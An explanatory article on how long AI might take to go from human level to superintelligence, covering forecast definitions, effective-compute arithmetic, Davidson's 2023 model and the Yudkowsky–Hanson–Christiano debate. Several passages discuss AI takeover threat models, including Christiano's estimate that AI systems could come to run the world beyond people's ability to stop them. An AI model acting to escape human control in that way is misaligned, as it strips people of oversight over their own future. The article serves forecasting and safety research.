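# How fast AI could go from human level to superintelligence, and what human policies could do to slow it

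## What counts as the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence

Takeoff is the period between the first human-level AI and the first superintelligence. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do essentially all cognitive work as well as a human professional. Superintelligence (ASI) far exceeds the best humans, or large organisations of humans, at nearly all cognitive tasks. Forecasts of the length of takeoff range from days to decades. Some of that disagreement is about technology, but a surprising amount is about how to define the start and end of takeoff.

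The case for a short takeoff goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Researchers now call this loop recursive self-improvement and usually reserve "intelligence explosion" for a loop strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less.

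Good's argument doesn't specify how long each machine takes to build its successor, or whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find. It also begins with a machine that is already superintelligent. Takeoff covers the period before that, when AI systems about as good as human researchers start to do AI research.

### One history, several lengths

People who study takeoff don't agree on what AGI is. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Around the start of 2026, the policy analyst Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 more or less qualified. Ajeya Cotra replied in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that it did not, and asked for clearer milestones.

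*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) defines AGI as AI at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is below a professional's standard. It defines superintelligence as AI that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. (The 2010 condition stops the imaginary experts from building a superintelligence and handing it the problem.) An AI that matches human experts across the board falls between the two definitions. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses a later starting point. In its *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), takeoff begins only with a superhuman AI researcher.

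Three widely used measures show how much such choices matter. One is a question on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asks for the gap between "weak AGI" and the first superintelligent AI. The interval starts with a single system that can pass a set of tests that a typical college-educated person would find easy. These include passing a Turing test of the kind once used for the Loebner Prize, reaching the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, and learning the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The interval ends with an AI that can do any task humans could do in 2021 as well as the best human in that field, or can learn to do so within a week. Those tasks include Nobel-worthy science, professional sport and serving food.

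Tom Davidson's 2023 model for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy measures the interval from AI that can automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can automate all of them. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tracks several milestones. One common interval runs from an "Automated Coder", which could replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project, to an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

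Now take one invented history, with dates chosen only to make the arithmetic easy:

| Month | Event | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One system passes the weak-AGI tests | Metaculus starts |
| 6 | AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks | Davidson starts |
| 24 | AI replaces a project's whole coding staff | AI Futures Project starts |
| 42 | AI can do all cognitive tasks at a professional's level | Davidson stops; AGI to ASI starts |
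| 48 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI Futures Project stops |
| 57 | AI far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | AGI to ASI stops |
| 60 | AI-designed robots match the best athletes and waiters | Metaculus stops |

With the same technology, the interval is 60 months by Metaculus's measure, 36 by Davidson's and 24 by the AI Futures Project's, while takeoff from AGI to superintelligence lasts 15. Davidson's interval ends when AI can automate 100% of cognitive tasks, which is roughly what it means to have AGI. His 36 months therefore come before the 15 months of takeoff and do not measure the time from AGI to superintelligence.

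### What the Metaculus number measures

The median answer to casens's Metaculus question was 42.2 months in November 2024. It had fallen to 29.9 months by July 2025 and was about 33 by late October. The latest available median, from some time after mid-May 2026, is 28.1 months.

The drop of fourteen months in under two years is small compared with the spread of answers, so it is weak evidence that forecasters changed their minds. The middle half of the forecast ran from 12 to 142 months in November 2024 and from 8 to 117 months in the 2026 reading. In July 2025 the forecast gave a 1.2% chance of a gap of less than a day and a 12% chance of one longer than fifty years. The number of forecasters also grew from 283 to 357, so newcomers may account for some of the change.

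All these figures are longer than a forecast of takeoff would be, because the bar for weak AGI is low. They include the months AI takes to get from a decent SAT score to professional-level work in every field, which come before takeoff begins. If AI had passed the weak-AGI tests a year sooner and everything afterwards had happened on the same dates, the answer would have been a year longer, even though AGI would have turned into superintelligence just as fast.

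Metaculus's other questions suggest that this preliminary stretch makes up a great deal of the 28 months. In the same 2026 reading, the median date was September 2027 for weak AGI and November 2030 for a "general AI system". That gap of 38 months is ten months longer than the whole predicted run to superintelligence, which would put superintelligence before general AI. That ordering shouldn't be taken literally, because about 1,900 people answered the question on general AI and 357 answered the one on the interval, and subtracting one median date from another does not give the median gap. Still, with a gap that large, it is hard to read 28 months as the time from AGI to ASI.

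But the weak-AGI tests can also make the interval look shorter. A single system has to pass all of them, so one awkward test can delay the interval's start. By mid-2026, as Genewein and colleagues note, AI had helped construct a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, a research problem far beyond any school exam. The Metaculus crowd still expected to wait more than a year for weak AGI.

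The forecast interval also depends on how superintelligence is defined. In *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, a related question with the same starting point, Barnett (2020) asked about a superintelligent "oracle", an AI that answers questions but does not act in the world. In late October 2025, the median forecast was 22.4 months for the oracle and 32.8 months for the superintelligence that must also excel at sport and cookery. A year earlier, the medians were 19.7 and 42.2 months. The oracle forecast had lengthened while the other had shortened, so whether Metaculus forecasts pointed to a faster takeoff depended on the question.

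### Compute, and effective compute

Most attempts to calculate the interval start from computing power, or compute. AI developers use training compute to build models, experiment compute to test ideas for better ones, and inference compute to run finished models, whether for customers or as automated researchers inside the company. All three uses draw on many of the same chips, so a developer running a million AI researchers may have little compute left for the experiments they propose.

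Better algorithms get more out of the same chips. Effective compute captures this by multiplying physical compute by the gains in algorithmic efficiency. If a new method reaches last year's performance with a third of the computation, a developer's effective compute has tripled without a single new chip. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors:

- Hardware improvements raise the compute that a dollar buys by about 1.5 times a year, a trend six decades old.
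- Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the past decade.
- Algorithms need about a third as much compute each year to reach a fixed level of performance, a factor of 3.

Genewein and colleagues round 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 down to tenfold a year, which multiplies effective compute by ten billion over ten years. They also cite an estimate of sixfold yearly gains from algorithms. Using 6 instead of 3 only doubles the annual figure, but it multiplies the ten-year total by about a thousand.

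This lets forecasters convert a gap in capability into a length of time. If superintelligence needs a thousand times the effective compute of AGI, tenfold growth a year would reach it in three years, and faster or slower growth would shorten or lengthen the wait. But nobody knows how much more effective compute superintelligence would need. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether capabilities grow in proportion to effective compute, which would make progress exponential, or whether each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor again, which would make progress steady. Recursive self-improvement could make growth faster than exponential, with the growth rate itself rising as AI improves, until some shortage slows it.

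The unit has its own weakness, which is that it depends on a separate measure of capability. Measuring a gain in algorithmic efficiency means finding how much training compute an old and a new method need to reach equal capability. The AI Futures Project made this point in a 2026 update to its forecasts, and added that treating training compute as one number that determines capability "seems increasingly fraught". It now displays a benchmark index by default.

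Cheaper computation can also transform the economy without producing superintelligence. Even if spending on chips stopped growing, the cost of a fixed AI workload would fall fourfold a year, by Genewein and colleagues' cautious estimate. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford today's most expensive AI work, even if AI had gained no new abilities.

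### Four routes and seven frictions

Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways from AGI to ASI, which could run at once and feed one another. The first is scaling, which continues the past decade's recipe of more compute, larger models and more data. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's, would fall short of superintelligence, even if none were a genius individually. The second is a change of algorithmic paradigm, which would replace the current way of training large neural networks with something more efficient or more capable, and is close to impossible to forecast. Third, groups of AGIs could become superintelligent collectively, just as research institutes outdo any one scientist. For example, an AGI chief executive could more or less literally talk to every employee, which would remove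 the need for layers of management. The fourth is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems write better code and designs for their successors, produce data that trains them, or divide up work so efficiently that they free resources for further growth. Only scaling has a historical record to extrapolate from, so the pathway that could make takeoff shortest is among those with the least data.

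Genewein and colleagues set these against seven frictions, most of which have a plausible remedy. High-quality training data may run out, though simulations and AI-generated data might replace it. Money, chips and energy may not grow fast enough, unless AI earns enough to pay for them or learns to need less. Current kinds of neural network may not be enough. Research may get harder once the easy discoveries have been made. By one estimate they cite, keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of chips, takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They answer that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, it would supply 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost in a little over a year. They concede that this counts growth in spending, which "the same cost" ought to exclude. Without that growth, their own factors give nearly two years, which is still very fast compared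 with training people. The "abstraction barrier" is the hypothesis that AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones from raw observation. They suggest that a model trained only on pre-Newtonian science would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If the hypothesis is right, AI would have to test new concepts against the physical world, at the speed of physical experiments. Developers may also have no way to measure general ability above the human level, and a self-improvement loop that optimises against a faulty test can stall or go wrong. Accidents, abuse or public backlash may also lead governments to slow AI down on purpose, although military and economic rivalry gives them a reason not to.

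### Technical limits, deployment and policy

That list includes both a shortage of training text and legislation. Distinguishing three kinds of limit helps in asking whether people can lengthen takeoff.

Technical inputs are the chips, energy, data, experiments and ideas that go into better AI. They would limit progress even if every developer and government wanted maximum speed.

Deployment means using AI outside the laboratory, which requires reorganising companies and building factories. Slow deployment need not delay an AI that excels at cognitive work, but it could easily delay Metaculus's robot athletes. Deployment also affects progress in the laboratory, because customers help fund the growth in hardware spending that accounts for the 2.5 in the calculation of effective compute.

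Forecasters differ in whether they account for deliberate policy, which includes laws, treaties and companies' own decisions to hold back, and they often don't say which they have done. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in 2026 that it had been unclear on the point, and that some of its forecasters had been assuming the opposite of what its documentation implied. Its forecasts now describe what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Metaculus asks how many months the gap will actually be, so its median includes the crowd's guesses about regulation. A longer Metaculus estimate could mean that its forecasters expect harder technical problems, or only that they expect governments to step in.

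Policy has to work through technical inputs or deployment. A cap on training compute limits a technical input. A ban on selling a model restricts deployment, but the developer can still use it in-house to build the next one.

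## The dispute over days or years: Yudkowsky, Hanson and Christiano

The argument about how long takeoff will last predates the models used to calculate it. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question in a long series of blog posts, and in 2011 they debated it again in person. They disagreed about whether a generally intelligent AI could raise its own abilities very quickly, an event they nicknamed "foom". Paul Christiano, who went on to lead alignment research at OpenAI, later offered a third view. He expected weaker AI to transform the world before the most powerful systems arrived.

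### Yudkowsky: high returns on thinking

Yudkowsky used "fast takeoff" to mean one that lasts hours or weeks, though looser versions of his view allow for months. He imagined a single project, perhaps a small one, whose AI passes some threshold and leaves every competitor behind.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) recast I. J. Good's argument as a question about investment. Yudkowsky argued that what matters is the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much thinking power an AI gains when it uses the thinking power it already has to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

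His favourite comparison is a nuclear chain reaction. Suppose each neutron in a pile of uranium produces, on average, *k* neutrons in the next generation. If *k* is 0.999, one neutron leads to about 1,000 in total before the reaction dies out. If *k* is just 0.2% higher, at 1.001, the number of neutrons grows about 2.7-fold in 1,000 generations and 22,000-fold in 10,000. In the same way, if each improvement an AI makes to itself leads to slightly too little further improvement, the AI depends on its human programmers to keep going, while a slightly better AI can improve faster and faster without them.

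Yudkowsky cited evolution as evidence that returns are high. Human brains are only three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have a similar layout, yet humans build nuclear reactors and chimpanzees don't get a tenth of the way there. Natural selection produced that difference within several million years, without exponentially more time or selection pressure for each step. So a modest change to a working design can apparently produce many new abilities at once.

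He also expected the necessary hardware to exist already. If the missing ingredient is an idea, computers will keep getting cheaper while researchers look for it, and whoever finds it can immediately use all the computing power that has accumulated. A program can move to a hundred times as many chips in an afternoon, while a human brain can't grow that fast. If the program also thought 10,000 times faster than a person, it would do a year of thinking in about 53 minutes.

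### Hanson: many small improvements

Hanson expected AI to change the world quickly. He estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 900 years when they farmed and every 15 years once they had industry. Another jump of that size would make it double every few weeks or months, but he rejected the idea that one project could make that jump alone.

Hanson argued that innovation mostly consists of many small improvements that different people make in different places and then sell or copy. A project that tried to invent all its own tools would fall behind competitors that bought the best tools from others. He thought minds worked similarly, with most of their power coming from the many things they know and relatively little from a clever overall design.

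One of Hanson's examples was Douglas Engelbart, who demonstrated the mouse and on-screen hypertext in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to build tools that would make it better at building tools, which is a form of recursive self-improvement involving people. Many of his ideas were right, but his laboratory didn't take over the computer industry. The ideas spread, and other firms made most of the money from them.

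Yudkowsky answered that AIs may not be able to trade parts of their minds as firms trade products such as the computer mouse, because one AI may be unable to use a piece of another's thinking. The success of large language models since then partly supports each man. One general design has learned thousands of tasks, as Yudkowsky would have predicted, but it first had to absorb a vast amount of human writing, and training the best models costs far more than a small project could afford.

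### Christiano: weaker AI comes first

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano objected that slightly weaker AI systems would already be profitable before one could take over the world. If someone can raise a huge sum to build an AI capable of takeover, he argued, then six months earlier someone could have spent half as much on a slightly worse AI and made enormous profits. Investors have a strong incentive to do this, so the strongest system will have to compete with many others that are nearly as good.

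In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, Christiano calls takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. World output currently grows by around 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. Christiano's test measures how economic growth accelerates and doesn't directly measure the time from AGI to superintelligence.

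When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated this in 2021, Yudkowsky agreed that the four-year doubling would not come first. He expected growth to stay near its usual rate until an AI powerful enough to end human control appeared. He said AI could already help design a vaccine in a day, but regulators and bureaucracies determined when people got it. He also doubted that a nearly finished technology earns nearly as much money as a finished one, noting that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of the ideas and 10% of the transactions.

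That example is weaker than it looks, because hardly anyone was investing in cryptocurrencies before Bitcoin. Christiano's argument applies best to large, competitive industries whose investors know what they are looking for, and AI is now such an industry.

### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a way to write all three positions down. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he proposed that

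rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that people or the system itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve, so it is high when a lot of effort produces a small gain. Bostrom thought a takeoff was unlikely to last decades, partly because recalcitrance might be low around the human level.

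In an example with invented numbers, an AI starts with an intelligence of 1 and does all the work of improving itself, with optimisation power equal to its intelligence. Recalcitrance starts at 1, and the first doubling takes 30 days. For simplicity, the rate of improvement stays fixed during each doubling. Each doubling must add twice as much intelligence as the last, but the AI also has twice the optimisation power, so the time per doubling changes only if recalcitrance does. Ten doublings multiply intelligence about a thousandfold.

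| Recalcitrance after each doubling | First three doublings | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 30, 15 and 7.5 days | 60 days |
| Stays the same | 30, 30 and 30 days | 300 days |
| Doubles | 30, 60 and 120 days | 84 years |

Yudkowsky's case belongs in the top two rows. In it, an AI supplies most of its own optimisation power, and improvement stays easy or gets easier.

Hanson would count the whole world's optimisation power in the numerator. Suppose all the world's firms and laboratories supply 99 units and one project's AI supplies 1. If that AI doubles in ability, the total rises from 100 to 101, and progress speeds up by 1%. The AI would have to double between six and seven times to contribute as much as everyone else, and its competitors would be improving too.

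Christiano expects the numerator to rise early. If human researchers supply 100 units and weak AI systems add 10, then 30, then 100, research has already doubled its pace before any AI can do the whole job. The acceleration could still become extreme, but people would have had warning.

The formula shows how much depends on one unmeasured trend. The first and last rows of the table start from the same AI but differ by a factor of about 500. The formula can't settle the dispute, though, because recalcitrance is little more than a name for whatever makes progress slow.

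### What the chimpanzee comparison proves

Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument by arguing that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for engineering ability, and that a trait that isn't being selected for can jump when some other trait crosses a threshold. AI developers, however, have wanted useful, general systems all along. If generality is valuable, they should find weak and clumsy versions of it early. Yudkowsky replied that this may explain why evolution didn't lead gradually to technology, but it doesn't show that a gradual path exists.

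Hanson stressed culture. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, farming about 10,000 and the steam engine about 300. Bigger brains evidently didn't produce industry by themselves, because people also had to accumulate and trade knowledge, which is how Hanson thinks all progress works. But chimpanzees had the same 300,000 years and accumulated very little, so the difference in brains still mattered.

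Brain size is also harder to interpret as evidence than it seems. Yudkowsky himself warned against treating the growth of hominid brains as a direct measure of how much intelligence extra brain adds. He took the growth as a sign that extra brain became more valuable over time, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved. The analogous claim for AI would be that better algorithms make additional chips more valuable.

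The comparison supports the claim that a small difference in design can eventually have enormous effects. It is much weaker evidence about how soon those effects would appear. Evolution took millions of years to produce the human brain, and people took hundreds of thousands more to build a nuclear reactor. A prediction of days needs separate evidence about how fast an AI can design, train and test its successor. AI systems trained on human writing also start with the results of human culture, so they skip the long time people spent building it up, but they can't make the same gain again.

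### Smooth progress can still be short

People in this dispute often use "slow" to mean "smooth". *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares gradual AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is almost level with the point a millimetre away.

Economic output can jump even when AI improves steadily. In *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, AI remains too small a part of the economy to affect total output until shortly before it becomes transformative. A comment on the same post, apparently by Christiano, works out where the boundary lies if AI can simply substitute for human labour. The answer is that AI output has to grow about threefold a year. Extending that example, suppose human output grows by 3% a year while AI output grows at a constant rate:

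| AI output multiplies each year by | AI output, relative to human output, when the first one-year doubling begins | Growth of the whole economy in the four years before | Christiano's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 119% | Slow |
| 5 | 32% | 49% | Fast |
| 10 | 12% | 26% | Fast |

Two of these three economies count as fast takeoffs, even though none contains a breakthrough or a threshold and AI grows by the same factor every year. In the same comment, the writer raises their probability of a fast takeoff, by this test, from 30% to 40–50%.

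*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth takeoff might even be the shorter one. If useful AI arrives early and spreads widely, more money and more capable AI assistants are available to build the next generation. In Christiano's picture, people therefore get more warning from strange and powerful AI systems they can see, but not necessarily more months between AGI and superintelligence.

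### Thorstad: why would growth keep accelerating?

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes Yudkowsky and Bostrom's shared assumption that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds ours. In his 2024 article *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, he argues that accelerating growth is rare and seldom lasts, so the assumption needs strong evidence, and he finds the published arguments too weak.

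He also has specific reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas get harder to find as a field matures. If nine steps of a ten-step process speed up, the tenth soon becomes a bottleneck. Chips and energy run into physical limits. Intelligence also seems to grow more slowly than the resources behind it. In chess, computing power has grown exponentially while playing strength, measured in Elo rating points, has risen roughly in a straight line.

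The chess evidence is the easiest to answer. Every 400 points on the Elo scale multiplies the stronger player's expected odds by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning. Whether progress looks linear or explosive depends partly on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for general intelligence.

Ideas becoming harder to find need not stop the loop either, if the number of researchers grows quickly enough. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that only thousands of people now work on frontier AI research, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. Better AI systems would then enlarge this workforce again. GovAI reads the preliminary evidence as suggesting that this feedback could overcome diminishing returns. That depends on whether each doubling of research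 effort yields more than one doubling of software efficiency. Eth and Davidson (2025) use data to try to answer this question in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*

Acceleration also doesn't have to last long. If superintelligence needed a thousand times the effective compute of AGI, ten doublings would be enough, even if Thorstad were right about everything after that.

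These replies do less to weaken his point about bottlenecks. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, believes that a runaway process has begun, but grants that AI assistance speeds up only the research work and doesn't add chips or data. If the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they wouldn't have built an atomic bomb in half the time. To double the overall rate of progress, AI must make research labour much more than twice as fast.

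### Where the parties stand in late 2026

Christiano has moved the most, at least on dates. He gave three public lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026, the second of them on controlling self-improving AI, according to the programme for the AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as putting the risk of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, with meaningful risk in the next six to twelve months. By takeover he means that AI systems run the world and people cannot stop them.

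He was more specific about superintelligence a few days later, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). Christiano, who had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking as a private citizen, gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if developers do not slow down. This forecasts a date, not the speed of takeoff, but if AI that can do essentially all cognitive work doesn't exist yet, then in that third of cases it has to appear and turn into superintelligence within the same year.

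That would probably count as fast by his own economic test. World output has grown by about 13% in the past four years, far short of a doubling. A four-year doubling could still come first, but only if factories, regulation and slow adoption held growth back for years after superintelligence arrived. Yudkowsky predicted that the economy would look fairly normal until very late, which fits such a future better than Christiano's original prediction does.

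But Christiano hasn't adopted Yudkowsky's story about a single insight. In the longer extracts in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano's main short-term worry is that companies are automating AI development, which rapidly increases the amount and quality of labour that goes into it. In this account, weaker AI builds stronger AI, as he always expected. Mowshowitz comments that, apart from the timing, this is close to the world Christiano might have described in 2016. Christiano also argued to Patel that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still outcompete people, so slow adoption elsewhere might not give them much extra time.

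Yudkowsky still expects superintelligence to be catastrophic, but *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, doesn't depend on takeoff lasting only days. In 2023, Hanson still argued that a sudden leap by one system was very unlikely.

Other forecasters now carry on much of the debate. Jane Street, the trading firm that hosted the 2011 debate, planned a new panel for October 2026, according to Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*. Two of the planned panelists, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the economic forecaster Ege Erdil, debated each other in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo gave a probability of over 50% that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. Both thought this gap fairly small. Their central expectations were much further apart, with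 Kokotajlo expecting superintelligence in 2027 and Erdil giving 2040 as his median date for full automation.

Much of the recent shift towards short forecasts followed METR's finding in November 2026 that AI was already accelerating progress at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts that AI may automate AI research soon, but denies that we can infer from this how quickly it would outperform experts in every other field. Those fields may require data that AI can't collect from inside a laboratory. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, argues that many recent gains came on tasks such as coding, where a computer can check the answer, and may not carry over to choosing good research questions or noticing that an approach has failed. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance could be low for writing code but high for much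 of what separates an excellent AI researcher from a superintelligence.

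## How chips and computing power set the pace: Davidson's 2023 forecast

Bostrom's formula has no numbers in it. Davidson (2023) supplied some in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. He estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to do 100%, the point at which it would be AGI. He weighted tasks by their economic value in 2020. To get this figure, he estimated how much more effective compute AI would need and divided it by how fast he expected developers to add it. He estimated the time from AGI to superintelligence separately and in much less detail.

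### The distance

Computer scientists measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. In the summary for Open Philanthropy, Davidson's median guess was that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ FLOP. The largest training run he knew of had used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so AGI would need roughly 300 billion times as much. Better algorithms reduce that requirement, and Davidson assumed this is their only effect. In his framework, developers reach AGI by improving and enlarging the current kind of neural network, without a new paradigm.

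Davidson then guessed that AGI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks. The evidence for that ratio is weak, and different comparisons give different figures. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and he thought two more jumps of that size might take AI from 20% to 100% of tasks, which would make the ratio 90,000. A comparison with human brains suggests a smaller ratio. A 10% larger brain is associated with about five extra IQ points, so by a very speculative extrapolation, a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points. That seemed to him more than enough to get from 20% to 100%. A neural network ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute, so this comparison puts the ratio at about 100 at most.

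It is also hard to automate only part of a job, because one person usually holds all the context for its connected tasks. An AI that could take over a fifth of the work without much reorganisation might therefore be nearly good enough to take over all of it. But AI is far better at some tasks than others, so it could do the easy fifth long before the rest. Davidson acknowledged that the comparison with brains leaves this out, because it treats intelligence as a single scale. He settled on a factor of 10,000 but thought anything from 10 up to 100 million was plausible.

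### The speed

Davidson first estimated how fast people alone would increase the effective compute in the largest training run. It would grow about fivefold a year while developers put a rising share of the world's chips into that run, then about 2.5-fold a year once that share could rise no further. At those rates, a 10,000-fold increase would take around eight years. A more careful calculation that includes extra bottlenecks gives twelve years.

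AI assistance cuts the twelve years to five. Davidson borrowed a standard economic model of automation in which research consists of many tasks that all need doing. If AI takes over half of them, people can concentrate on the other half and research output at least doubles. AI can also do far more of its own half than people ever did, which helps further, though the human half increasingly holds everything up. In general, when AI automates a share *x* of the tasks, output rises by at least 1/(1 − *x*) and, on Davidson's best guess about bottlenecks, by at most the cube of that:

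- 20% automated: 1.25 to 2 times the output
- 50% automated: 2 to 8 times
- 75% automated: 4 to 64 times

The extra output goes into both software and chip research, so effective compute grows faster, AI automates more tasks, and research speeds up again. The supply of equipment limits this speedup. Davidson's "wild guess" was that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment could speed up chip research about a hundredfold. For software research, the limiting equipment is the computing power needed for experiments.

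Davidson also assumed that investors would "wake up" once AI could automate about 6% of cognitive tasks, and that spending would then rise as quickly as munitions production does in wartime.

The model calculates the requirements for the easiest tasks from the same two guesses, the requirement for AGI and the 10,000-fold ratio. This is hard to defend, because evidence about the hardest tasks should not make the easiest ones easier. Suppose new evidence shows that AGI is a thousand times harder than Davidson thought, while AI that can do 20% of tasks is exactly as hard as before. In the model, 5% automation then becomes about twelve times easier, which brings the investment boom forward.

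### The probabilities

Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. The median takeoff, by his definition, lasted 2.9 years. He then lowered the median AGI requirement by a factor of 100,000, to 10³¹ FLOP, and repeated the runs. The median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years, and the median date for full automation moved from 2043 to 2034.

He then adjusted these results by hand. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, to allow for sudden jumps in capability, and lengthened the rest by around 30% for practical delays such as gathering data. His post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives the resulting probabilities, all on the condition that AGI arrives by 2100:

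| Time from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | If AGI needs about 10³⁶ FLOP | If AGI needs about 10³¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | 10% | not given |
| Less than 1 year | 25% | 40% |
| Less than 3 years | 50% | 70% |
| Less than 10 years | 80% | 90% |

If AGI is easier to build, takeoff is shorter, for two reasons. If AGI is only a little way beyond today's systems, AI that can do 20% of tasks must be even closer to it. Developers would also reach the 20% mark while using a small share of the world's chips, so they could close much of the remaining gap just by buying or renting more.

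The chance of a fast takeoff also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. Davidson expected AI to automate AI research before most other work, so by the time it could do 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it would already be speeding up its own development. If takeoff is instead measured from when AI can do 20% of AI research to when it can do all of it, the chance that it takes less than a year falls from 25% to 10% (with the higher requirement).

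### From AGI to superintelligence in under a year

Davidson's best guess was that the next stage would take less than a year "absent humanity choosing to go slower", and he thought humanity should go slower. His definition of superintelligence is close to the one used here.

Davidson illustrates his reasoning with an example, which Astral Codex Ten reproduces. Suppose 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, so a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI arrives, the easy ideas have been used up, and a doubling requires a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. A developer trains AGI over four months with the equivalent of 10³² FLOP, then uses a tenth of the same chips to run copies of it as researchers. If each copy needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, those chips can run 100 million copies. At that scale, the next doubling would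 take about two weeks, though Davidson allowed about a month.

The example relies on AGI taking so much computing power to train that any developer able to do it must own an enormous number of chips. If training took only 10²⁸ FLOP and everything else stayed the same, the same tenth would run 10,000 copies, half the number of human researchers in the example. Davidson warned that below 10²⁸ FLOP there might be too few AGIs to accelerate research much, and that expensive experiments or training runs lasting several months could also slow progress. He still expected superintelligence within a year.

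Davidson worked out this part of the forecast much less thoroughly than the rest. His random runs vary the time to AGI, and he gave no comparable table of probabilities for the time after AGI.

### Which inputs have moved

Several inputs to Davidson's forecast, which dates from the first half of 2023, now look too slow. He guessed that investors would recognize AI's potential in about 2034, which a 2023 Astral Codex Ten post already called far too late. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI. OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

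Davidson expected world spending on AI chips to double about every three years after the wake-up, and computation per dollar to double at the same rate at first. Together, these would multiply the total computing power of new chips by 1.6 each year. The actual figure since 2024 has been about 2.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Training runs have grown too. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, over thirty times Davidson's starting figure.

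The largest revision is to the rate of software progress. Davidson deliberately made the conservative assumption that algorithms for training AGI double in efficiency every 2.5 years. GovAI now uses an estimate of 4.5 months. Davidson said at the time that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years and shorten takeoff.

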